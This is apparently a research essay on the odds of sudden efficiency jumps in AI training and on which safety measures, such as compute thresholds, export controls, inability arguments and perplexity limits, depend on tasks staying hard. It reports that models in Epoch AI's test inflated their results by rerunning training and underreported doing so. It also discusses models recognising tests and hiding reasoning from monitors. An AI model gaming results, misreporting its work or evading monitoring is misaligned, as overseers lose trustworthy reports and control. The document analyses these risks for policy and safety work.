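| Reference class | What counts as an event | Yearly rate | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology trends | A robust jump of at least 100 years | 0.1% | 1% |
| Famous conjectures | Someone settles one particular conjecture | 0.7% | 7% |
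| Families of algorithms | Exponential running time becomes polynomial | 1.4% | 13% |
| Young cryptographic schemes | Someone breaks one particular scheme | 6% | 45% |
| AI training methods since 2012 | A tenfold saving | 7% | 51% |

Technology trends resemble AI research in that people measure progress on a continuous scale and spend money to improve it. But the 1 percent figure is for jumps of a century or more. Jumps of at least ten years were about six times as common in AI Impacts' data, which would give a rate of about 6 percent. Even a ten-year jump is about five times the size of a tenfold saving, which equals a jump of 2.1 years, so the technology rate is almost certainly too low for a saving of that size.

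One good idea can settle a conjecture, and perhaps one can also overcome an obstacle in AI. But the 7 percent is the chance of settling one named problem, while training could become cheaper in many ways, such as through a better network design, better data or a better rule for adjusting the network's weights. If there were 20 independent ways, each with a 0.7 percent chance of success a year, the chance that at least one would succeed within ten years would be 75 percent. Nobody knows how many ways there are, or how many of them would cut the cost at least tenfold.

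Cryptanalysts and AI researchers both try to do a known task with less computation, often on designs that nobody fully understands. But most schemes counted as broken had lost nearly all their security. Tenfold faster attacks are routine. Claude Mythos Preview made an attack on seven rounds of AES at least 200 times faster, but AES is still secure. The 6 percent rate also includes the years just after a scheme's first review, when breaks are most common, whereas the transformer is already nine years old.

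AI's record is the closest match, but it contains very few cases. One estimate is that the transformer reduced the compute needed 77-fold at the scale of 2017. Another is that it was equivalent to only about two years of progress, or a slightly less than tenfold reduction. Reasoning models saved about tenfold in compute. Counting one qualifying event in 14 years gives the 51 percent in the table, and counting two would give 76 percent. Even if one is the correct count, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 40 percent a year.

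Together, these rates suggest perhaps a 20 to 50 percent chance of a tenfold saving beyond trend within ten years. A few percent is a more reasonable estimate for an advance that passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Both ranges are judgements, because there is no formula for how much weight each class deserves.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Estimating from base rates assumes that AI is typical of its reference class. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent researchers on AI risk, have argued for years about whether it is.

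In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. Applied to training methods, this means that a tenfold saving would usually come after twofold and fivefold ones. Christiano adds that an AI slightly less capable than an extremely intelligent one would already transform the world, so the last step would change less.

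According to *Yudkowsky contra Christiano on AI takeoff speeds* (Alexander, 2022), Yudkowsky's best-known analogy for a sudden advance in AI is the nuclear bomb. No weapon halfway between TNT and a fission bomb came first. A chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, and one insight might take AI across a similar threshold. AI Impacts' data give some support to both Yudkowsky and Christiano, since the bomb was a real jump but also an extreme case, the largest robust jump in the study.

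Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten begins with a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to develop as industry did, with many people improving many technologies and each improvement providing a starting point for others.

A recent result from the AI company Magic fits Hanson's picture. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching a leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about 50 times less computation, and credits "tens of changes" to the network, the training procedure and the data. Thirty changes that each make training 8 percent more efficient would together make it ten times more efficient. Outsiders learned of the whole gain at once, although Magic had been working on it since its troubled first attempts after late 2024. The saving also varied by subject, from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions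 to mathematics problems, so the difficulty of reaching a tenfold threshold could depend on the test.

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found one forecast on which they differed. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then have favoured Yudkowsky by two to one, a modest change, since both had thought the result unlikely.

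Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about a far larger event than a tenfold saving. Two years of progress could arrive early without contradicting Christiano's view, and that would be much smaller than the jump Yudkowsky fears.

### AI Impacts' review of the arguments

Like Christiano, AI Impacts collected the arguments in 2018. It announced the collection in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, where it complained that the debate had changed few minds. The collection, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, covers eleven arguments for a jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. AI Impacts found none of them convincing but considered the question open.

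One argument for a sudden advance is that intelligence may be simple. If a single algorithm accounts for most of it, finding that algorithm will bring enormous progress in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused discontinuities. It would change its view if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The cap set and sensitivity proofs in mathematics are some evidence of the second kind, because they take only a few pages and improved exponentially on earlier bounds. But these are two successes picked from a field in which most short ideas fail.

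Yudkowsky and others also argue that a small change in design may produce a large change in ability, because humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees after a short period of separate evolution. AI Impacts answers that much of human success may come from language and shared knowledge instead of individual intelligence, and that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering. A developer who aims directly at those abilities might pass through the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

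Software also spreads quickly. A company that discovers a better training method can use it in its next training run without building a new factory, then run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software. A new audio player can reach millions of computers within days, but it replaces one that was nearly as good. So copying can enlarge a jump that has already happened, but it does not create one.

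The main argument against a sudden advance concerns investment. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would not jump much. A tenfold saving on a billion-dollar training run is worth $900 million, so by the same reasoning AI companies should already have found any saving that is cheap to find.

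The record of collapses somewhat weakens this reply. Companies can only fund searches in directions that someone has thought of, and the theorem used to break SIKE had been public for 25 years before the attack. Leading AI companies also build on the same basic design, so they could all overlook the same alternative. Still, cryptographers had far less money than AI companies have today, and heavy spending should make large, easy efficiency gains rarer.

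### When AI does the research

AI Impacts was also unconvinced in 2018 by the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster. It noted that feedback loops are common but rarely come to dominate, and it wanted quantitative evidence that this one would be different. Some evidence of that kind now exists.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much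 of what METR saw also had several plausible readings.

Better methods seem to be an important part of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that much of the recent gain came from algorithms that use the same computation or less, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026). A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also called more efficient use of computation a very large component.

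Faster research could produce a tenfold saving without any single breakthrough. If methods had been improving threefold a year and their pace doubled, they would improve ninefold in a year, three times the improvement expected from the old trend. At triple the pace, they would improve 27-fold, or nine times the expected improvement. Anyone counting sudden advances must therefore define the trend beforehand and decide whether to include a year of many quick improvements.

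Whether the acceleration continues depends on what Davidson and others call r, roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI methods doubles for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

If research effort has been doubling every year, a 3.3-fold yearly gain in efficiency gives an r of 1.7, and the 2.5-fold gain at a fixed budget gives 1.3, so the correction does not change the conclusion in this example. The uncertainty in the yearly gain matters more. Published estimates range from 1.6-fold for methods alone to tenfold for all training, which would put r between 0.7 and 3.3.

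Faster research should also make single large discoveries more frequent. If it doubled every rate in the table, the ten-year chance would rise from 7 to 13 percent at the conjecture rate and from 45 to 70 percent at the cryptographic rate. But AI may speed up some kinds of research much more than others. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people still made a small share of the decisions about direction. A discovery like the transformer would be one of those shifts.

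### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a training method by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and asking each to develop a better one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this technique. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results.

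Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing one. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent, but its method slowed training considerably, and the 15 percent figure compares the methods after similar amounts of time. Sol's improvement also seems to have come from existing techniques it had access to.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest ones. Fable 5 described this in its notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Doing this can make a useless method look good. If a method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

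Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among them by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. The method was therefore difficult to carry out, even for models that probably knew the idea.

The test is good evidence that these models could not yet replace a research team, but it covers only one human method and a modest budget. AI companies can give their agents far more computation. Owen and Bye also note that recent models do much better than models from a year earlier would have. And a researcher who fails to match one published result may still find something else, so we can infer little from the test about how often thousands of agents working for a year would succeed.

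### Cheap proofs and expensive experiments

Sol and Fable 5 did badly in the same year that AI models settled several famous conjectures. A likely explanation is that mathematical ideas are easier to check. Lean can confirm a formal proof without an experiment, and anyone can verify the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with school calculus. A model can therefore discard thousands of failed attempts and keep the one that succeeds.

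Testing a training method requires training a model. OpenRSI, a project preparing tests of AI agents on real model development, estimates that one run of its pretraining task takes 18,432 hours on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. That is six times the whole budget in Epoch AI's test. At $2.50 an hour, the run would cost about $46,000, and it trains models much smaller than the leading ones. Magic's run that matched DeepSeek cost about $500,000, and its largest run cost about $4 million.

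Suppose a model proposes 1,000 ideas and one of them works. If a check costs a dollar and is never wrong, finding the good idea costs at most $1,000. If each check is a $50,000 training run, testing them all costs $50 million. If 5 percent of the useless ideas also pass by luck, about 50 false successes will need retesting.

Small experiments use less compute but can mislead. Magic found that many changes that improved tiny models did not help large ones. Small experiments can also underestimate a method, because some methods, such as the transformer, save far more compute at large scale than at small scale.

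The way developers train models may widen the gap between mathematics and research. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which helps with proofs and programs but much less with choosing a research direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November tests, in which models also tried tasks that required judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

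Training methods are still easier to judge than research directions, because each experiment produces a numerical result. The main obstacles to testing them are money and time, and companies with large data centres have more of both than outside testers. If these companies learned to predict large-scale results from small runs, checking ideas about training would take much less time and money, and AI's success in mathematics would be a better guide to what it could do for AI research.

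### Evidence that would change the estimate

A sudden drop in pretraining loss, the error a model makes when predicting text, would be one of the most direct signs of a new method. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend in November 2026. Kaplan (2026) then published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But a curve of loss against date doesn't show whether a drop came from a better method or a larger budget. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, so a discovery like reasoning models might not appear in it.

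Davidson wants companies to publish how well their new methods perform with the previous year's amount of computation. A tenfold gain on that measure that came mostly from one change would be strong evidence for the kind of jump Yudkowsky expects. If the gain came from dozens of small changes, as Magic's did, it would support Hanson and Christiano, though it could matter just as much in practice.

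A repeat of Epoch AI's test could also raise the estimate, if a model matched a human method it had never seen and reported its results honestly. Success with several methods would be much stronger evidence than success with one. The estimate should fall if the acceleration METR measured fades, or if better data show that r is clearly below 1.

A single year without a jump would barely change the estimated rate. One tenfold saving in 14 years gives a rate of 7.1 percent a year, and a 15th year without another would lower it only to 6.7 percent. A second clear case next year would raise it to 13 percent.

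## Which AI safety measures depend on something staying hard?

Some AI safety measures work only while a particular task stays hard, such as training a capable model with few chips or forging a digital signature. They rely on *persistent difficulty*, the assumption that the task will stay hard for as long as the measure must work. The table lists the main examples.

| Measure | Difficulty it assumes | Possible warning | What would still work |
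|---|---|---|---|
| Computation thresholds | Dangerous models need very large training runs | Developers match older models with less computation | Duties based on tests of the finished model |
| Chip export controls | The same, and banned chips are hard to replace | Strong models from developers with few chips | A relative lead for countries with more chips |
| Inability arguments | Nobody can get the model to do the harmful task | Success on parts of the task | Monitoring and limits on access |
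| Filtered open-weight models | Restoring the missing skill is expensive | Failed filters on similar models | Outside defences, such as fixing software flaws |
| Encryption and signatures | Breaking a scheme takes too much computation | Partial attacks | Physical security, inspections and schemes based on other mathematics |
| Perplexity limits | Models become more capable mainly by predicting text better | Capability rises while perplexity stays flat | Capability tests and waiting periods |

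### Thresholds in training computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has a similar purpose but applies above 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

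Training computation is a convenient basis for a law because developers can calculate it before they start. But legislators care about it only as a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes a less reliable one as methods improve.

Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes slightly more than 10^26 operations, and then someone finds a method ten times as efficient. The table assumes that developers use Nvidia H100 chips at about 40 percent of their top speed and pay $2.50 an hour per chip.

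| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Just over 10^26 | Just over 10^25 |
| Chips needed for a 90-day run | About 32,000 | About 3,200 |
| Cost of the run | About $174 million | About $17 million |
| Above California's threshold | Yes | No |
| Above the EU's threshold | Yes | Barely |

The model is as dangerous as before, but many more organisations can now afford to train it, and California's threshold no longer covers it. Reducing the training compute by a few percent more would take it below the EU's threshold too.

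Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gain takes about two years. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it takes one year. A sudden advance mainly deprives legislators of the time to respond.

California's threshold already misses some leading models. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold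 to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

The strongest models may still be above 10^26 operations. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" does not rule out Claude Fable and Claude Mythos having used more. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods save a factor of three, in which case matching it would still take 10^26.

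The EU's law can adapt more easily. The Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it as a systemic risk based on the model's abilities or reach. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The power to designate models would still work if training methods changed, but the Commission would first have to find out that a small training run had produced a dangerous model.

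Lowering a threshold can also burden developers of weaker models. A developer that still uses old methods and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations will get a much weaker model than an efficient rival, but a 10^25 threshold imposes the same duties on both.

Outsiders may learn of an advance too late to adjust the threshold. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than over the previous three years or so. OpenAI published the data only on 22 November, nine months after the change. The signal was also ambiguous. According to Radar Digital, METR's range for the speedup was four to ten times, and measures of capability did not accelerate to the same extent.

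### Chip export controls and international agreements

The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. If these controls left a developer with 5,000 H100s, the 10^26-operation run in the example would take about 19 months, and the model would probably be out of date by then. If the run needed only a tenth as many operations, it would take about two months.

Developers in countries with more chips would benefit from the same saving. If one side has ten times as many chips as the other, it can still train with ten times as much computation after both adopt the new method. Export controls are therefore better at preserving a lead than at keeping a particular ability out of reach. A lead may be enough in a military or commercial competition, but it helps little in stopping anyone from training a model that could help make a biological weapon.

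Chips also limit how many experiments a company can run and how many copies of a model it can operate, even if training the model takes less computation. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said Claude models had needed little computation but stressed that computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research.

Recent evidence on the chip controls is hard to interpret. The Chinese company Moonshot says its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, the score may show only that the controls can be evaded, but if it is false, Moonshot needed less of the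 restricted hardware to build a strong model than the policy assumes.

Some proposed international agreements would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking chips. These proposals assume that a group of chips too small to attract attention is also too small to be dangerous. The commenter backslashN points out that one of them, Plan A, would make new training methods public, on the grounds that inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need fewer than 10^26 operations, smaller unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to use those methods. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as planned.

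Negotiators could also ban research into more efficient training, so that the agreement would not depend on chips alone. But a new idea is much harder to detect than a data centre, and the ban would also stop research with harmless uses.

### Arguments that a model is unable to do harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried to or a user asked it to. The supporting evidence is that testers tried to get the model to perform dangerous tasks and failed. The evidence that a mathematical problem is hard is also a record of failed attempts.

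A model that fails every attempt at a task can still be close to succeeding. If it fails 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be almost 6 percent. If the task has 20 independent steps, a model with a success rate just under that limit gets each step right about 87 percent of the time. Halving its error rate on each step would raise its chance of completing the whole task to about 25 percent.

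A test's result also depends on the software and instructions that testers use with the model. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games without further training. An argument from inability therefore applies to a model together with the best methods testers knew for using it, and people may discover better ones after its release.

Tests will probably become harder to trust. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so failing the test would be weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

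The clearest warning would be progress on individual steps of the task. If the argument fails for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict access, monitor its use or withdraw it. But many current monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and they work only if the model has trouble hiding its plans. Pachocki expects this kind of monitoring to deteriorate too.

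### Open-weight models with dangerous material removed

Developers of open-weight models publish the files that contain the trained network, so anyone can run and modify it. The developers cannot monitor its users or recall copies. One precaution is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This depends on the model not acquiring the dangerous skills some other way, and on users being unable to add them easily.

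Moonshot did this with hacking. It removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, measured the effect and published the weights in November. According to Constantin, the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws gave these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
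| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot built the model on the same base as K3 and gave it much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The effect was small probably because finding and exploiting a flaw mostly requires general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve.

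Moonshot said it did not want to extend what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the unfiltered one would have scored above it. But the removals protect the public very little, because an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead. Maier calls Moonshot's account frank but notes that nobody outside the company could check the numbers before Moonshot released the weights.

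An easy way to restore missing skills would affect every filtered model already released, and developers could do nothing about the existing copies. Before release, they can test how much effort it takes to restore a skill, but this gives only a lower limit on the risk because methods will improve while people are still using the model. Defences that do not depend on the model would still help. Software companies can fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences.

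Filtering may be worthwhile even if it only delays misuse. It costs little compared with training, though it can remove knowledge that defenders need. The stronger objection is that a developer may treat filtering as proof that a model can't assist misuse, and so release a model it would otherwise have kept on its own servers.

### Encryption and digital signatures

AI companies use encryption to keep outsiders from copying their models' weights. A thief who obtains the weights of a leading model avoids the cost of training it and can remove its safeguards. Companies usually encrypt the weight files with a symmetric cipher such as AES, but the systems that exchange the keys usually depend on public-key schemes, which have failed much more often.

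Weights do not need to stay secret forever. If better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability threefold each year, after four years a developer could train an equally capable model with about one-eightieth of the original computation. A thief who recorded the encrypted weights and decrypts them only then gains much less than one who decrypts them immediately. But the model could still be dangerous if it reached someone who could not have trained it.

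Some protections for model weights, such as limits on outgoing bandwidth, don't depend on a problem staying hard. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up about 3 terabytes if each parameter needs one byte. If a data centre's outgoing connection carries at most one megabyte a second, sending a full copy takes about 35 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Better compression would shorten this, but probably by a factor of a few rather than a million. However, a limit this strict also slows legitimate work and may leave too little capacity for a popular service.

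Digital signatures prove that a software update came from the right company, and they could support international agreements by letting chips sign reports of how they are being used. If someone could forge the signatures, inspectors could no longer tell real reports from false ones. Even a rumour that this was possible might make governments suspect each other's reports.

The greatest weakness would be a key built permanently into a chip. If a signature scheme has a 2 to 6 percent chance of being broken each year, the scheme has a 10 to 27 percent chance of being broken during a chip's five-year life. Designers can reduce this risk by adding a second scheme based on different mathematics, such as NIST's SLH-DSA standard, which relies only on hash functions. Its shortest signatures are 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA. The difference matters for a busy website but hardly at all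 for a chip that signs one report an hour, which would produce less than 200 kilobytes of SLH-DSA signatures a day.

Inspectors could also visit data centres, measure their electricity use and compare the results with the signed reports. These checks don't depend on a signature scheme staying secure, but visits are expensive, and governments may refuse them for fear of espionage.

### Choosing a measure that survives a change of method

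*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress in AI. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. Its logarithm, or pretraining loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower value means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.70 means p is typically about 50 percent, and 0.68 about 51 percent.

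Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. He suggests that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and pass each limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over computation because it reflects gains in training efficiency. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient and a company uses the saving to train a better model, perplexity falls even though the computation may stay the same. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz called perplexity much better than computation alone for this reason. Perplexity can also change quickly enough to make a limit urgent. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from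 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the earlier rate and under seven weeks at the later one.

But companies' scores are not directly comparable. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 70. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their scores (loss per token) are 0.70 and 0.54. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's look much closer to any limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this problem if both companies used the same text.

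Kaplan welcomed the proposal on 4 December but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The gains from reinforcement learning, which loss leaves out, have been large. Anthropic's internal capability index combines many tests:

| Model | Capability index | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Nearly the same as o1 |
| o1 | 142.5 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3 |
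| o3 | 149 | Higher than GPT-4.5 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital cautions that the two companies measured loss on different data and that the capability tests did not all use the same setup. Still, Mowshowitz similarly reads OpenAI's graph as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models had become far more capable.

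Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to a limit by changing their training in ways that worsen the score without weakening the model. Another objection is that they might shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

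Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would still be informative after a change of method, but they are slower to take and depend on good tests.

| Measure | Reflects more efficient pretraining | Reflects better reinforcement learning | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
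| Training computation | No | No | Before training |
| Perplexity | Yes | No | During pretraining |
| Tests of the finished model | Yes | Yes | After training |
| Speed of AI research | Yes | Yes | Months later |

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a perplexity limit despite its faults, but prefer other ways of slowing AI down. They think that independent auditors could catch obvious manipulation, but that what counts as manipulation may sometimes be unclear. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models could become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, in which case the limit would come too late.

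They also worry that a limit could itself cause a sudden jump. If companies keep finding better methods but cannot use them, the improvements accumulate. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the first training run after a two-year limit would be nine times as efficient as the last one before it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods. They still think a temporary limit would help, because the delay gives people more time to prepare.

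Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future leading models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). The rule does not require a measure of progress in pretraining, because the delay would work the same way whether the new model came from more computation, better pretraining or better reinforcement learning. But someone must still decide which models are capable enough to count, and if research speeds up, a company can make more progress with its older models while it waits.

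### Designing for the end of difficulty

Cryptographers limit the damage from better attacks by leaving a safety margin, such as the last three rounds of AES-128. Regulators could do the same by setting a computation threshold at a tenth of the level they consider dangerous. If progress is threefold each year, that margin would last about two years, but a single tenfold advance would use it up. The lower threshold would also burden the developers of many harmless models. A margin helps only if advances are limited in size. It would not have saved SIKE, because the attack broke even the largest version within a day.

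Expiry dates limit how long people rely on an outdated assumption. The record of AI training methods since 2012 suggests about a 7 percent chance a year of a tenfold saving beyond the trend. At that rate, the chance of such an advance is 30 percent during a safety case that lasts five years, but less than 4 percent during one that lasts six months. More frequent reviews give reviewers a chance to take the advance into account, though they don't make it less likely. They also add work and may become a formality. Legislators also need to decide what happens if nobody completes a review in time. If the rule lapses, an expiry date could leave the public less protected than an outdated threshold would.

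Developers can also combine measures that rely on different assumptions, as hybrid encryption does, but a shared cause can still defeat them all. Suppose two safeguards each have a 20 percent chance of failing over some period, and half of that risk comes from a shared cause, such as a much more capable AI model. The chance that both fail is then about 11 percent, compared with 4 percent if they were independent. A computation threshold and an export control combine poorly because the same training method would weaken both. Export controls and DNA screening have much less in common. But each extra safeguard costs money, and adding several weak ones may give a false sense of security.

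Basing legal duties on tested capability avoids using computation as a stand-in for it. But a model must exist before anyone can test it, and by then someone could steal it. Tests of dangerous abilities are also expensive, and a company has an incentive not to look too hard for abilities that would bring it extra duties. Using both measures reduces these problems. A low computation threshold could determine which developers must test their models and secure their weights during training, and the test results could determine their other duties. Training a very efficient model might still take less computation than the threshold, so regulators would also need the power to order tests of models below it.

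Finally, organisations can practise replacing a safeguard before it fails. Without preparation, replacement can take many years. NIST called for post-quantum cryptography schemes in 2016, and the US government's current deadline for moving its own systems to them is 2030. An AI company could regularly change its signing keys, switch its servers to a backup encryption scheme and practise withdrawing a model from its customers. These exercises can cause outages, and a mistake in one could create a new weakness. They also would not help with a model whose weights are already public, because the developer cannot replace other people's copies.
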